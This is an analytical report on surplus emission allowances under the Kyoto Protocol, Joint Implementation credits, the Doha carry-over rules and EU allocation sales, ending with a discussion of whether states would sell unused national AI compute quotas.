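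European companies could use ERUs in the EU's carbon market, up to a limit, but they could not use AAUs. This was probably because an ERU was supposed to represent a specific, measured cut in emissions, while a surplus AAU might have required no effort. By April 2015, companies had used more than 560 million ERUs there, nearly two thirds of all those issued.

EU rules excluded ERUs generated by forestry and land-use projects. Ukraine approved seven projects that paid farms to stop ploughing and classed them as something other than land use, which they plainly were. Kollmuss and colleagues suspect it did this to make the credits easier to sell in Europe.

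### Testing whether the projects needed JI

The researchers drew a random sample of 60 from the 642 projects and programmes registered by spring 2014. They matched it to the overall mix of host countries, approval routes and technologies, weighted by expected credits. Six had no design document available, which left 54.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without JI, so the researchers looked for signs that the credits had influenced the decision to invest. One sign was timing, since an owner who was counting on the credits would presumably have applied for them at about the time the project began. The researchers accepted the claim that the credits had mattered if the delay was three years or less, treated it as questionable at three to five years, and judged it implausible if the delay was longer.

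They also checked the developer's argument that the project needed JI, which was often a calculation that the investment would not be profitable enough without the credits. Of 21 projects that compared their returns with a benchmark or an alternative investment, only two gave enough detail for an outsider to repeat the calculation. Developers also set a high threshold for profitability, requiring an average return of 15.8 per cent, compared with 9.3 per cent for projects in developing countries. At the lower threshold, more than half of the JI projects that gave a figure would have counted as profitable enough without the credits.

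If both the timing and the argument were questionable, the researchers classed the claim as implausible.

| Claim that the project needed JI | Projects | Share of the sample's ERUs |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 12 | 14% |
| Questionable | 16 | 12% |
| Not plausible | 26 | 73% |

The problem grew worse towards the end of the commitment period. Almost half of all JI projects were approved in 2012, and these produced 71 per cent of the ERUs. All of them claimed credits for earlier years. Some projects in the sample had started in 2002 and first applied ten years later. One Ukrainian project went from its first official letter to receiving its ERUs in less than 40 days.

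The largest group of projects, with 219 million ERUs, dealt with waste heaps at Ukrainian coal mines. These heaps still contain some coal and can catch fire. Most of the projects dug out the coal and claimed credit for the fires this prevented. Surveys had found that 78 or 83 per cent of the heaps in a region had burned at some time, and the developers concluded that the same share of the coal in their own heaps would have burned between 2008 and 2012. That doesn't follow, because a heap that catches fire once in fifty years may well not burn in any particular five. The credits also imply that the heaps supplied about 30 per cent of Ukraine's coal, which the researchers thought highly unrealistic. Ukrainian press reports described digging coal out of the heaps as a profitable business in its own right.

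### The estimate of 600 million tonnes

JI had issued 872 million ERUs by March 2015. If three quarters of them represented no additional cut, and 95 per cent came from states with a large surplus, then about 620 million did not offset the buyers' extra emissions. The study rounds this to 600 million tonnes and estimates that about 400 million of those tonnes weakened the EU carbon market's target.

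The researchers acknowledge that their judgements were partly subjective and relied on public documents. Early projects with thin paperwork may have been better than they looked, and one with convincing paperwork may still have been unnecessary. The sample is also small, and 14 large projects account for 68 per cent of its ERUs, so a different sample could have given a noticeably different share.

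A separate review of the six largest project types rated three as low quality: the coal heaps, Russian projects to use gas that oil fields would otherwise burn off, and improvements to gas pipelines, mostly in Ukraine. These three types alone received about 419 million ERUs. Another 30 per cent of all ERUs came from types that the review rated as questionable.

The 600 million figure is a better estimate of how many empty credits JI produced than of how much it raised emissions. The study compares JI with a world in which countries met their targets at home. But without ERUs, European companies could have bought more credits from projects in developing countries, and those credits were also in oversupply. Many of the projects had already been built, so buying their leftover credits would not have cut emissions further.

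### The Russian gas plants

Some projects did need JI but received far too many credits. Kollmuss and colleagues describe two Russian chemical sites that destroyed waste gases, drawing on a companion paper by two of them. One gas, HFC-23, is a by-product of making a refrigerant. Under Kyoto's accounting, a tonne of it causes as much warming over a century as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying a tonne could earn 11,700 ERUs. Those credits were worth more than €117,000 in mid-2011, when an ERU still sold for more than €10. Destroying a tonne of the other gas, SF6, could earn about twice as much.

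These payments far exceeded the cost of destroying the gas, so a plant could profit by making more waste. The first two projects originally used a UN method with safeguards against this. In June 2011 they dropped the safeguards and applied the change back to January 2010. Waste output jumped to levels the plants had never reported. A third project, which never had such safeguards, shows a similar jump. Most of the increase came from producing more waste per tonne of product, and only a little from making more product.

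The companion paper estimates that the plants received 28 to 33 million excess ERUs, or 66 to 79 per cent of those issued for the periods without safeguards. Making the extra gas did little direct harm to the climate as long as the plants destroyed it, but the credits did harm by letting buyers emit more. The estimate of 600 million probably leaves out most of these excess credits, because it counts projects that would have happened anyway, and these plants had no reason to destroy the gas except to earn credits.

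A state without a surplus would have had to replace those 28 to 33 million AAUs, but Russia had a surplus and did not need to. Russia's rules barred major changes to a project after approval, but such changes happened anyway.

### The developers' case

The developers made their case mainly in the project documents. Those running the coal-heap projects said that preventing fires cost more than paying the fines for them. Ukrainian gas companies said they had no reason to extend their networks at their own expense. Both claims may be true, but Kollmuss and colleagues found little evidence for them in the documents. In 2011, the Russian plants said their original documents had been wrong about how much HFC-23 they had previously destroyed. One auditor had confirmed the original version, and another confirmed the new one.

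The rules allowed late applications, and credits could be backdated to 2008 so that early projects would not lose out because officials were slow. This is a reasonable defence for some Russian projects, because Russia approved none until 2010. It is weaker for Ukraine, which was issuing letters of endorsement by 2004. An official at the responsible Ukrainian agency acknowledged to the researchers that it "did not make a big issue of additionality".

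In BusinessGreen's *Kyoto protocol's carbon credit scheme 'increased emissions by 600m tonnes'*, an unnamed senior UN official thought the study "probably correct" and described the flood of credits in 2012 as a mixture of crime and retaliation against the EU for deciding to ban credits from industrial gases. Retaliation may have played a part, but the approaching end of the commitment period is enough to explain the rush, because project owners had little reason to expect another chance to turn old investments into credits.

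A surplus did not have to lead to bad projects. Poland expected a large surplus, yet about 70 per cent of its ERUs came from destroying nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants, the only one of the six main project types that the study rated highly. Poland's rules excluded projects that already existed or that the law required, although it approved some wind farms years after they were built. A surplus removed the financial penalty for approving worthless projects, so whether they were stopped depended on the government.

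### What refusing AAUs achieved

The countries that sold the most AAUs were not the ones that issued the most ERUs.

| Country | AAUs sold | ERUs issued |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 47 million | 503 million |
| Russia | none known | 266 million |
| Estonia | 72.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Hungary | at least 8 million | 7.4 million |

Estonia sold AAUs and hardly used JI, while Russia, which found no buyers for its AAUs, issued a huge number of ERUs. This fits the idea that JI was a substitute for direct sales, though Russia and Ukraine also had far more heavy industry than Estonia, and so more potential projects.

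The boycott still had some effect. Even 872 million ERUs were only a small part of a surplus of about 13 billion AAUs, so most of it never reached a buyer in either form. The sellers also earned much less per unit. By the end of 2012 an ERU cost less than 20 cents. At that price, all of Ukraine's ERUs would have brought in about €100 million, less than a quarter of what it earned from 47 million AAUs. (It sold some of them earlier for more.)

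But the EU's ban on AAUs kept out less hot air than it seemed to, since about 400 million tonnes' worth entered the same market as ERUs. These ERUs may have been worse than openly sold AAUs in one respect. A government that bought AAUs from Ukraine knew it was buying surplus and could at least demand greening in return, whereas a company that bought ERUs received certification that the cuts had already happened. The large supply of ERUs also helped push the price so low that some genuine Ukrainian projects, such as those capturing gas from landfills, were no longer worth running.

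The EU's limit on the total number of project credits was more useful than its ban on AAUs, because it applied however the seller labelled the surplus. Buyers could also have refused ERUs from states with a large surplus, or checked the projects themselves. At least one buyer's government had to approve each project, so governments that objected to hot air had a chance to stop it. Most approvals came from governments that made no real assessment, including Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Germany was the only country the researchers found that examined projects as a buyer. It approved 45 projects and rejected three.

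## What became of the unsold surplus

When the first commitment period ended in 2012, the former communist states still had billions of surplus AAUs that they had not sold, either directly or as ERUs. At the Doha climate conference that December, governments let them keep the allowances for later but made them almost impossible to sell.

### The right to save allowances

Article 3.13 of the Protocol let states carry over all their unused allowances. *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained* (Kollmuss 2013) attributes 5.8 billion of the surplus allowances to Russia and 0.8 billion to Poland, the largest holder in the EU.

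Holders of the surplus said it belonged to them. Ukraine attached a note to its target for the second period, 2013 to 2020, rejecting any limit on the use of "this legitimately acquired sovereign property". Every party had accepted the carry-over rule, which has a sensible purpose. If unused allowances expired, a state already below its cap would have no reason to cut further unless it could find a buyer in time.

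Critics feared that states would use old allowances to meet their 2020 pledges instead of cutting emissions. According to Kollmuss, most governments saw AAUs as a currency for meeting Kyoto targets, with no value outside the treaty. Owning AAUs also did not oblige any other government to accept them, which weakens the property argument.

### Ways to limit the old surplus

African states, small island states and Brazil each proposed restrictions, and in August 2012 they combined them into a joint proposal for the developing countries. Switzerland made its own proposal shortly before Doha. The main options were to tax sales of old allowances, limit how many a state could buy, let states use them only for their own emissions, or cancel them.

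The earlier two-country example shows how these differ. The seller has saved 40 allowances from the first period. In the second period, the seller's cap is 60 and the buyer's is 80. The buyer would emit 120 without a cap. The seller would emit 60 if its economy stays depressed, or 80 if it recovers.

| Treatment of the 40 old allowances | Total emissions if the seller stays at 60 | Total emissions if the seller would emit 80 |
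|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 180 | 180 |
| 2 per cent levy on sales | 180 | 180 |
| Buyer can purchase at most 2 | 142 | 162 |
| Seller can use them only for itself | 140 | 160 |
| Cancellation | 140 | 140 |

If whoever receives the levied allowances sells them, the levy raises money but doesn't reduce emissions. African negotiators were interested in it as a source of income. *SB 36 and AWG Highlights*, a bulletin from the May 2012 talks, mentions a suggestion to turn AAUs into money for the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change.

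Cancellation gives the lowest emissions but also stops the seller from growing. Domestic use looks like the fairest compromise, since the best argument for Russia's generous allowance was that its economy might recover. But it needs a further rule, because otherwise the seller could cover its own emissions with the 40 old allowances and sell 40 of its new ones, bringing the total back to 180.

### What governments agreed

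The Doha decision, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013), combined several of these ideas:

- States could carry over all their unused AAUs, but had to keep them in a separate account, the "previous period surplus reserve".
- A state could use its own reserve only for emissions above its new assigned amount, which closed the loophole just described.
- It could buy AAUs from other states' reserves only up to 2 per cent of its own assigned amount for the first period.
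- Only states with a target for 2013 to 2020 could trade allowances for that period.
- The Adaptation Fund would receive a 2 per cent levy on the first international transfer of AAUs.

The requirement to have a new target excluded Russia, which had declined to take one. Point Carbon (2012) estimated that this reduced the surplus that states could carry forward from 13.1 billion to 7.3 billion AAUs. The requirement also excluded Japan, the largest buyer in the first period.

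The 2 per cent limit let the remaining buyers purchase very little. Norway's first-period allowance was about 250 million AAUs, so it could buy about 5 million left over from that period. Kollmuss reports a projection that Norway would be 89 million AAUs short by 2020.

Most of the possible buyers also said that they would not buy any of the surplus. Australia, Japan, Monaco and Norway declared that they would not purchase carried-over assigned amount units (AAUs), and Switzerland and Liechtenstein that they would not use other states' old AAUs. The European Union said only that its own climate law did not allow member states to use carried-over AAUs towards their 2020 targets. These were political statements, and Japan's made no practical difference because it could no longer buy anyway, but together they covered almost every possible buyer. Apart from Ukraine itself, the only states outside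 these declarations and the EU's joint target were Belarus and Kazakhstan. Purchases were limited to 2 per cent of a state's first-period allowances, and neither state had a cap in that period, so on a literal reading their limit was zero.

The declarations did not stop a state from using its own surplus. Australia, for example, had a projected surplus of 159 million AAUs from the first period and promised only that it would not buy other countries' surpluses.

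Kollmuss also notes a loophole in the EU's statement. European companies could keep about 2 billion unused permits from the EU's carbon market for use after 2012. Each permit had a matching AAU, so the EU might need up to 2 billion old AAUs to carry the permits forward. This would not have helped Ukraine, because EU governments already had about 4 billion spare AAUs.

### Cancelling new hot air

Limits on the old surplus would have achieved less if the new targets had created another one. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) therefore proposed a second rule, which became Article 3.7 ter of the Protocol. If a state's allowance for 2013 to 2020 was larger than eight times its average yearly emissions in 2008 to 2010, it had to cancel the difference:

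AAUs cancelled = new assigned amount − (average emissions in 2008–2010 × 8)

Ukraine had chosen a target of 76 per cent of its 1990 emissions, far more than it was emitting. The figures below use the yearly amounts in Kollmuss's paper, multiplied by eight.

| Ukraine, 2013–2020 | Millions of tonnes |
|---|---|
| Allowance under its chosen target | 5,652 |
| Average emissions in 2008–2010, times eight | 3,119 |
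| AAUs to cancel | 2,533 |
| Projected emissions | 3,537 |
| Shortfall after cancellation | 418 |

Ukraine would go from a large new surplus to a shortfall of 418 million units. It had more than enough old AAUs to fill the gap, but on Kollmuss's reading it could not use them. The decision allowed a state to draw on its reserve only for emissions above its assigned amount before cancellation. For Ukraine that amount was 5,652 million tonnes, well above its projected emissions, so it would have had to make further cuts or buy units to cover the shortfall.

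Oddly, Ukraine could have solved this by choosing a much stricter target. At about 42 per cent of 1990 emissions, its allowance would have been 3,119 million from the start, with nothing to cancel. It could have covered the rest of its emissions from its reserve. The text was confusing enough that informed people disagreed about it. According to Parnell's *Belarus threaten to leave Kyoto Protocol after Doha controversy*, Alexey Kokorin of the environmental group WWF-Russia thought Ukraine would use its old hot air to meet the new limit.

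Across all the states with new targets, the rule would cancel 3.6 billion AAUs and turn a projected surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion. About 98 per cent of the cancelled AAUs would come from Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, and the rest from Australia.

The EU would not have to cancel any AAUs, because it applied the rule to its members as a group. Kollmuss reports that if the rule had applied to each member separately, they would have had to cancel more than 2.7 billion AAUs in total, including 723 million from Romania and 437 million from Poland. The EU could reasonably reply that its joint target was below its recent emissions and that it had pooled its targets in the first period too. But applying the rule to the group preserved Romania's generous allowance, while Ukraine lost its own. Poland had resisted any change to the carry-over rules, and the EU agreed on a common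 position only in the second week of the conference.

Kollmuss expected the cancellation rule to improve JI projects too, because it would leave fewer host states with a surplus. The improvement would depend on governments not letting host states convert their old AAUs into ERUs.

The cancellation rule was a treaty amendment, so unlike the limits on old AAUs, it had no legal force until enough countries ratified it. It took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

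### Objections from Russia, Ukraine and Belarus

Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had offered what they called a compromise before the final session in Doha. According to the UNFCCC record, they proposed deleting the surplus reserve, the 2 per cent limit and the cancellation rule, and asking a technical committee to look for "fair, legally consistent and environmentally sound" options for the following year. That would have left the surplus unrestricted for the time being.

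The conference was already a day late when its president, Abdullah bin Hamad Al-Attiyah of Qatar, passed the main decisions in two minutes and overruled Russia's objection, according to Wuppertal Institute's *Doha*. Climate Home News reported that the Russian negotiator, Oleg Shamanov, called this "an outrageous violation". Christiana Figueres, the head of the UN climate secretariat, replied that everyone had heard Russia's objection, but accepting it would have changed the texts so much that governments could not have adopted them.

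Russia had a fair complaint about procedure, since UN climate talks are supposed to work by consensus. Its interest in the substance is harder to explain, because it had announced two years earlier that it would not take on a second target. It still wanted to keep its allowances, perhaps to use them in a later agreement. Kollmuss expected holders of surplus to ask for recognition of their "past efforts" in the treaty planned for after 2020.

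Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan threatened to leave Kyoto. They said the cancellation rule would hold back their economies, and a Belarusian negotiator said he would advise his government to withdraw. The threat was less powerful than Russia's had been before 2004, because the treaty could not then enter into force without Russia. The departure of these three countries would also remove nearly all of the new hot air.

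They had more effect on the talks. In June 2013, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine asked for a new agenda item on how the UN climate conferences made decisions, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–14 June 2013* (2013). The dispute blocked all work in one of the two permanent negotiating bodies for the whole session. AOSIS, the group of small island states that had proposed the cancellation rule, complained that this included talks on loss and damage, the harm that climate change does to vulnerable countries. The group lost two weeks of work on this issue, which was one of its priorities.

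Governments clarified the rule in 2015. Draft UNFCCC wording would have let former communist states without a first-period target, such as Belarus and Kazakhstan, count enough of their cancelled AAUs to cover their actual emissions. They would have had room to grow but no extra allowances to sell, much like under the reserve that den Elzen and colleagues had suggested for Russia. The wording would not have helped Ukraine, which had a first-period target. According to the UNFCCC, when Ukraine finally submitted its accounts for that period in 2017, it included a list of units to carry over, so it had evidently not given up its claim.

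### After Kyoto

The Doha decision did not cancel the old surplus or specify what would happen to it after 2020. Article 3.13 still let states save AAUs, but governments did not need to settle the matter because there were no more Kyoto targets to use the units for. The European Commission's *Report on the additional period for fulfilling commitments under the Kyoto Protocol* (2023) explains that the EU would not ask to carry units forward because no third commitment period was expected.

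Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own emissions target, whereas Kyoto's negotiators could contest each other's targets before signing. The Paris Agreement also lets countries trade emission reductions, with the seller adjusting its accounts so that the same cut isn't counted twice. These rules could produce hot air again, because a country can set its target above its business-as-usual emissions and sell the difference.

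Kollmuss hoped that Doha would set a precedent requiring countries that joined later agreements to choose targets that created no surplus. The Paris Agreement has no equivalent of Article 3.7 ter. Its trading rules require reductions to be real and additional, but a similar requirement had little effect under JI.

### Spare allowances inside the EU

EU governments meanwhile set up a smaller market among themselves. A 2009 law, the Effort Sharing Decision, limited each member state's yearly emissions from 2013 to 2020 in sectors outside the company carbon market, mainly transport, buildings and agriculture. A state received one annual emission allocation (AEA) for each tonne within its limit and could sell any it didn't need.

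Germany went over its limits and needed more than 11 million AEAs, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to pay millions for EU emissions targets missed*. In October 2022 it agreed to buy them from Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Hungary. Clean Energy Wire also reported that the European Environment Agency had listed Bulgaria among six states that missed their 2020 targets, so Bulgaria presumably had spare allocations from earlier years.

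The public Czech contract, Czech Republic and Germany's *Agreement for the Purchase of Annual Emission Allocation Units* (2022), commits Germany to buying 3,789,668 AEAs for €1 each, with an option on exactly twice as many until February 2023. Together these come to 11.4 million, which matches Germany's reported total, so Germany probably split its purchases equally among the three sellers and kept the Czech option in case the other two failed to deliver. If the other two charged the same price, Germany paid about €11.4 million to cover its whole shortfall.

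All three sellers promised to spend the money on green projects. According to BMWK's *Germany acquires emission allowances for failures to meet climate targets* (2022), a statement from the German economy ministry, Hungary would buy electric buses, Bulgaria would renovate schools and other public buildings, and the Czech Republic would make homes more energy-efficient. The Czech terms are tighter than those in most of the Kyoto deals:

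- The Czech Republic must deliver the AEAs before Germany pays.
- It must spend the money on its existing home renovation programme within five years, with no more than €500,000 going on administration and publicity.
- An auditor approved by both governments checks the spending and the emission cuts every year.
- Germany can inspect the accounts and the projects at any time.
- If projects fall through, the Czech Republic must offer comparable ones.

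These terms make it harder to lose or misuse the money, but €1 for each tonne sold still pays for little reduction in emissions. If renovation costs €40 for each tonne saved, as in the earlier insulation example, the greening ratio is 0.025. Renovation funded by the Czech sale would save about 95,000 tonnes, compared with the 3.8 million that Germany bought. The savings would also come years after 2020, under new limits, and might free allocations that the Czech Republic could sell again.

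The purchase could not raise Germany's 2020 emissions, however, because that year was long over. Any damage came earlier, if German governments did less about cars and heating because they expected to find cheap allocations. The German ministry noted that the EU as a whole had stayed within its limit for these sectors. Kyoto's sellers had used the same defence, and it has the same weakness here.

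The market still exists, but most governments had no need to buy during 2025 and 2026 because EU law first checks compliance with its new 2021 to 2030 limits in 2027, for the years up to 2025. According to the *Experience report* from DEHSt, the German emissions trading authority, if fuel suppliers exceed the planned total in Germany's national carbon market in a year when the country also misses its EU limit, the government must cover the excess through the flexibility that EU law allows, which can include buying other states' allocations. EU registry rules (European Union, 2026) also let a state move surplus credits from forests and land use into its own account for these limits, or to another state's land-use account. The Czech Republic owes Germany yearly reports until November 2026 and a final one a year later, so it may still be spending money from the 2022 sale.

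### Buying within one legal order

Unlike most of Kyoto's potential buyers, Germany neither refused to buy surplus from eastern Europe nor left the scheme the way Canada had left Kyoto. A member state can't drop one climate law without breaking EU law or leaving the Union, so Germany had to find the allocations somewhere. It also had no reason to doubt that purchased allocations would count, since the EU had made the rules for both the limits and the sales.

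Germany also paid far less, getting greening, audits and inspections for €1 per allocation, about a tenth of what Japan and Spain had paid for AAUs. The timing may explain much of the low price, because the limits for 2013 to 2020 had expired and the sellers had little other use for their spare allocations. One round of purchases by one country is also weak evidence. But Germany still asked for green projects, although it had a clear legal right to buy without them. A shared legal order seems to have settled whether the allowances were valid, but the government still needed to show voters some benefit from the spending.

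## Whether states with unused compute quotas would sell them

Kyoto and the EU's effort-sharing law both limited each country's total emissions, so a country could have part of its allowance left over to sell. No international agreement limits how much AI computing power ("compute") a country may own or use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technology for enforcing such limits, describes the international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation. No state has yet had a spare compute quota to sell, so whether states would sell them has to be inferred from Kyoto, American export controls and the market in rented chips.

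### Limits that leave nothing to sell

Most proposals would limit the compute used in a single training run rather than a country's total compute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that treaty proposals set a threshold for training compute and regulate any AI that exceeds it.

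A limit on the compute used in each training run gives a state nothing to sell. Suppose the limit is 10 units, and state A trains 20 models of 10 units each while state B trains none. A has used 200 units within the rules, and it has no reason to pay B, because it can start another run whenever it likes. If B could transfer its "unused" 10 units so that A could train a model of 20, the limit would no longer hold each run to 10 units. If each state instead had a total budget of 100 units a year, A would be 100 short and B would have 100 to sell.

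*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals that describe verification or enforcement in detail, none of which sets a total amount of compute for a country. Four of them limit the compute used in a training run. The strictest bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another sets the limit at 10²⁵, and the other two set it at 10²⁷. Those two also cap processing speed, measured in operations per second. The remaining four proposals focus on verification and leave the threshold open.

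Two of the eight would also cap chip production. That would limit the world's total compute, and governments could in principle divide the chips among themselves, but the policies Koopmanschap and Barten list include no such division. Their comparison leaves out papers that deal mainly with institutions, so it could have missed a quota scheme. Still, there seems to be no published plan for states to sell unused national compute quotas.

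This is probably because the proposals are meant to prevent a single dangerously capable model. An aggregate budget alone wouldn't do that, since a state could use all of it on one training run. A treaty might include both kinds of limit, in which case states could trade only the aggregate budget.

### Permits for companies

The nearest proposals would give tradable permits to companies. In February 2026 Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, suggested that a regulator should decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute for them in each period. Developers would need permits to cover their runs and could trade them. The number of permits would also depend on risk. If a run uses 100 units and independent evaluators give a careful developer a multiplier of 0.8, it needs 80 permits, while a careless one with a multiplier of 1.5 needs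 150. (These multipliers are made up.)

Christoph's scheme has an aggregate cap, but a state without AI developers would have no permits to sell. Such a state would instead benefit from the auctions, whose revenue could pay for auditors and infrastructure in emerging economies. This resembles the idea of paying Russia in money instead of allowances, with the advantage that the money comes from developers rather than taxpayers.

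Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose free allowances for running AI models after training, known as inference. They leave training out because they think a cap on it would damage research. Their formula is roughly

allowances = amount of computing × benchmark energy per operation × adjustment factor

If the benchmark and the adjustment factor are both 1, a company that does 100 units of computing gets 100 allowances. If it needs only 0.8 allowances per unit, it has 20 left to sell or save. The surplus comes from efficiency, and a company that does no computing gets no allowances. If the same formula were applied to countries, a state without data centres would have no surplus to sell. The formula also wouldn't limit the total number of allowances, because a company that computes more receives more.

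Their model of how a company responds is useful for thinking about states. The company chooses its amount of computing, x, according to

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where a is the cost of a unit of computing, b is the price of the allowance for it, and k reflects how strongly more computing improves the result. If k is 1 and a is 0.01, the company uses 10 units when there is no allowance market. With an allowance price of 0.01 it uses about 7.1. If it received allowances for 10 units it sells 2.9, and if it received allowances for 5 it buys 2.1.

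In the model, the size of a company's allowance does not affect how much it computes, only how much it buys or sells. If states behaved the same way, giving a poor country a large quota would not lead it to build more data centres. It would sell whatever quota it couldn't profitably use at the market price. But the model covers a single year and does not include saving quota for later, so it leaves out most of the reasons a state might have for keeping its quota.

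### Who would have a surplus

Compute is far more concentrated than people or wealth. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had about 15 per cent. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, measured the power capacity of AI data centres and found 13.8 gigawatts worldwide in 2024, with 67 per cent in the United States. Under documented expansion plans, the American share would rise to 73 per cent by 2030, and the ten largest markets would together have 93 per cent.

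Both datasets rely on incomplete public information, and Chinese facilities may be harder to find. But compute is so concentrated that fairly large errors would not change which states are short and which have a surplus.

The table is based on the assumptions that governments cap world compute at its existing level, 100 units, and that this compute is distributed among countries as in the supercomputer data. The United States has roughly 4 per cent of the world's population and a quarter of its economic output, and China has about 17 per cent of each. A minus sign means that a country's quota is smaller than its existing use.

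| Quotas follow | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | −71 | +2 | +69 |
| GDP | −50 | +2 | +48 |
| Existing chips | 0 | 0 | 0 |

China has a small surplus, but it would almost certainly be a buyer, because American export controls have kept its companies from getting as many advanced chips as they want.

If quotas were allocated by population, India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would hold the largest surplus, much as Russia did under Kyoto. Much of the rest would go to other populous countries with few AI data centres, such as Nigeria, Pakistan and Indonesia. If quotas were allocated by GDP, more of the surplus would go to western Europe and Japan, which have the money to build data centres and ambitions to use them. These countries would probably be less willing to sell, so the choice of formula would affect the size of the market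 as well as who earns from it.

Quotas based on existing chips would most resemble Kyoto's caps, which were based on past emissions. They would create no surplus at first, but one could appear later if a country's AI industry shrank after the base year, as Soviet industry did after 1990. Countries that have barely started building would have good reason to reject this formula or demand extra room to grow. If they could sell that extra room, they would have an incentive to ask for too much, as critics saw under Kyoto.

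### The American chip caps

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration wrote national compute quotas into law with the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips to most of the world. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the limits "national chip caps". Eighteen allies could buy freely, and the United States would normally refuse sales to China and other countries under American arms embargoes. Every other country got the same cap of about 50,000 advanced chips.

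The unofficial copy of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) gives the exact cap as 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP), the measure of chip speed used in American export law. The cap covered the chips licensed to a country from 2025 to 2027. A government that gave the United States assurances on technology security could have its cap doubled.

India and Tuvalu had the same quota, which gave Tuvalu about five advanced chips per inhabitant. The small states could never have used most of their share. Roughly 150 countries were in this middle group, and their caps added up to about 7.5 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

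Countries couldn't have sold their unused share of the chip caps either. The caps limited the export licences that the United States would grant, and the clauses that set them include no way for one country to transfer its share to another. Unlike an AAU, which belonged to Ukraine once Ukraine had issued it, a chip cap belonged to nobody, and the United States could change it.

Unused quotas might have had few buyers anyway, because large companies could get chips in other ways. According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, companies that passed a security review received their own allocations, which did not count against the host country's cap. A company could get up to 320,000 chips over two years this way, more than six times the national cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips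 didn't count against the cap either.

The rule never affected national totals in practice. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A new rule released on 16 November 2026 formally ended the old one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced".

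The episode provides little evidence of how states would behave as sellers, but it shows how an AI leader might treat quotas. The United States set the quotas by itself and offered larger ones to governments that followed its security policies.

### Reasons to sell and reasons to hold

A state with hardly any data centres could sell its quota more easily than use it. Bornstein and Bedi value a leading Nvidia chip, the H100, at $30,000, so filling a quota of 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion before buildings and electricity. If a foreign company paid a tenth of that for the right to run the same chips elsewhere, the state would receive $150 million, which is more than Tuvalu's economy produces in a year. The one-tenth figure is a guess, but even a much lower price would be attractive to a small government.

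A state that hopes to build an AI industry later has a reason not to sell its unused quota. Russia valued its high Kyoto cap partly because it left room for emissions to rise if the economy recovered. This is a good argument against selling a quota permanently, but a weak one against selling a single year's use of it. A state that expects to need its quota in 2035 loses nothing by selling what it can't use in 2030, unless the treaty lets it save unused compute or negotiators base the next round of quotas on past use. If quotas depend on past use, leaving the quota idle wouldn't help either, and the state would do better to attract some data centres.

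A state could also bargain with its unsold quota, much as Russia did with its ratification of Kyoto in talks on joining the World Trade Organization. In exchange for the quota, it could ask for access to the best AI models, a share of new chips or a data centre on its own territory. Such a deal would have no visible price, and outsiders would find it hard to tell what the state had received.

Unlike the other reasons not to sell, security has no good parallel in Kyoto. Selling hot air to Japan did not make Japan more dangerous, but selling compute quota to an AI leader could strengthen a military rival or make a powerful ally harder to refuse. Yet each small state would know that its own refusal made little difference. If 69 units of surplus are spread over more than 150 countries, most could sell without noticeably changing the balance of power, even if they would all be worse off when everyone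 sold. India is large enough that its decision alone would matter, which is one reason to expect it to be more cautious.

A government that relies on the United States for defence or on China for loans might have to sell its unused quota to that country cheaply, or promise not to sell it to the other.

Small states with no AI industry would probably sell most of their unused quota each year. Large states would more likely hold some back or trade it for investment.

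### Fishing days and satellite positions

Small states have sold comparable entitlements. A group of Pacific island countries, including Kiribati, Nauru, Papua New Guinea and Tuvalu, sets a yearly limit on the number of days boats may fish for tuna in its members' waters. The members divide these days among themselves and sell many of them to foreign fleets, at or above an agreed minimum price. This resembles an aggregate budget with national quotas. Members with few large fishing boats have not left their days unused in the hope of building a fleet, although Papua New Guinea has used access to its waters to attract canneries.

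Foreign boats have to enter the islands' waters to catch the fish, so the islands can turn away or fine a fleet that doesn't pay. Sellers of compute quota would lack this power, and their quota would have value only as long as the buyer's own government respected the cap.

From the late 1980s, Tonga claimed positions above the equator for communications satellites, through the United Nations agency that coordinates them. It had no satellites and claimed far more positions than it could need, then leased some to foreign operators through a private company. Established operators complained that it was claiming positions in order to trade them. Tonga's example shows that a small state will sell an entitlement it can't use, and that it may seek the entitlement in order to sell it.

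Both examples involve small economies with few other sources of income, so they are better evidence of what Tuvalu would do than of what India or Japan would do.

### Stronger demand than under Kyoto

Kyoto's sellers mostly failed to find buyers, but demand for compute looks much stronger. In 2026 the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

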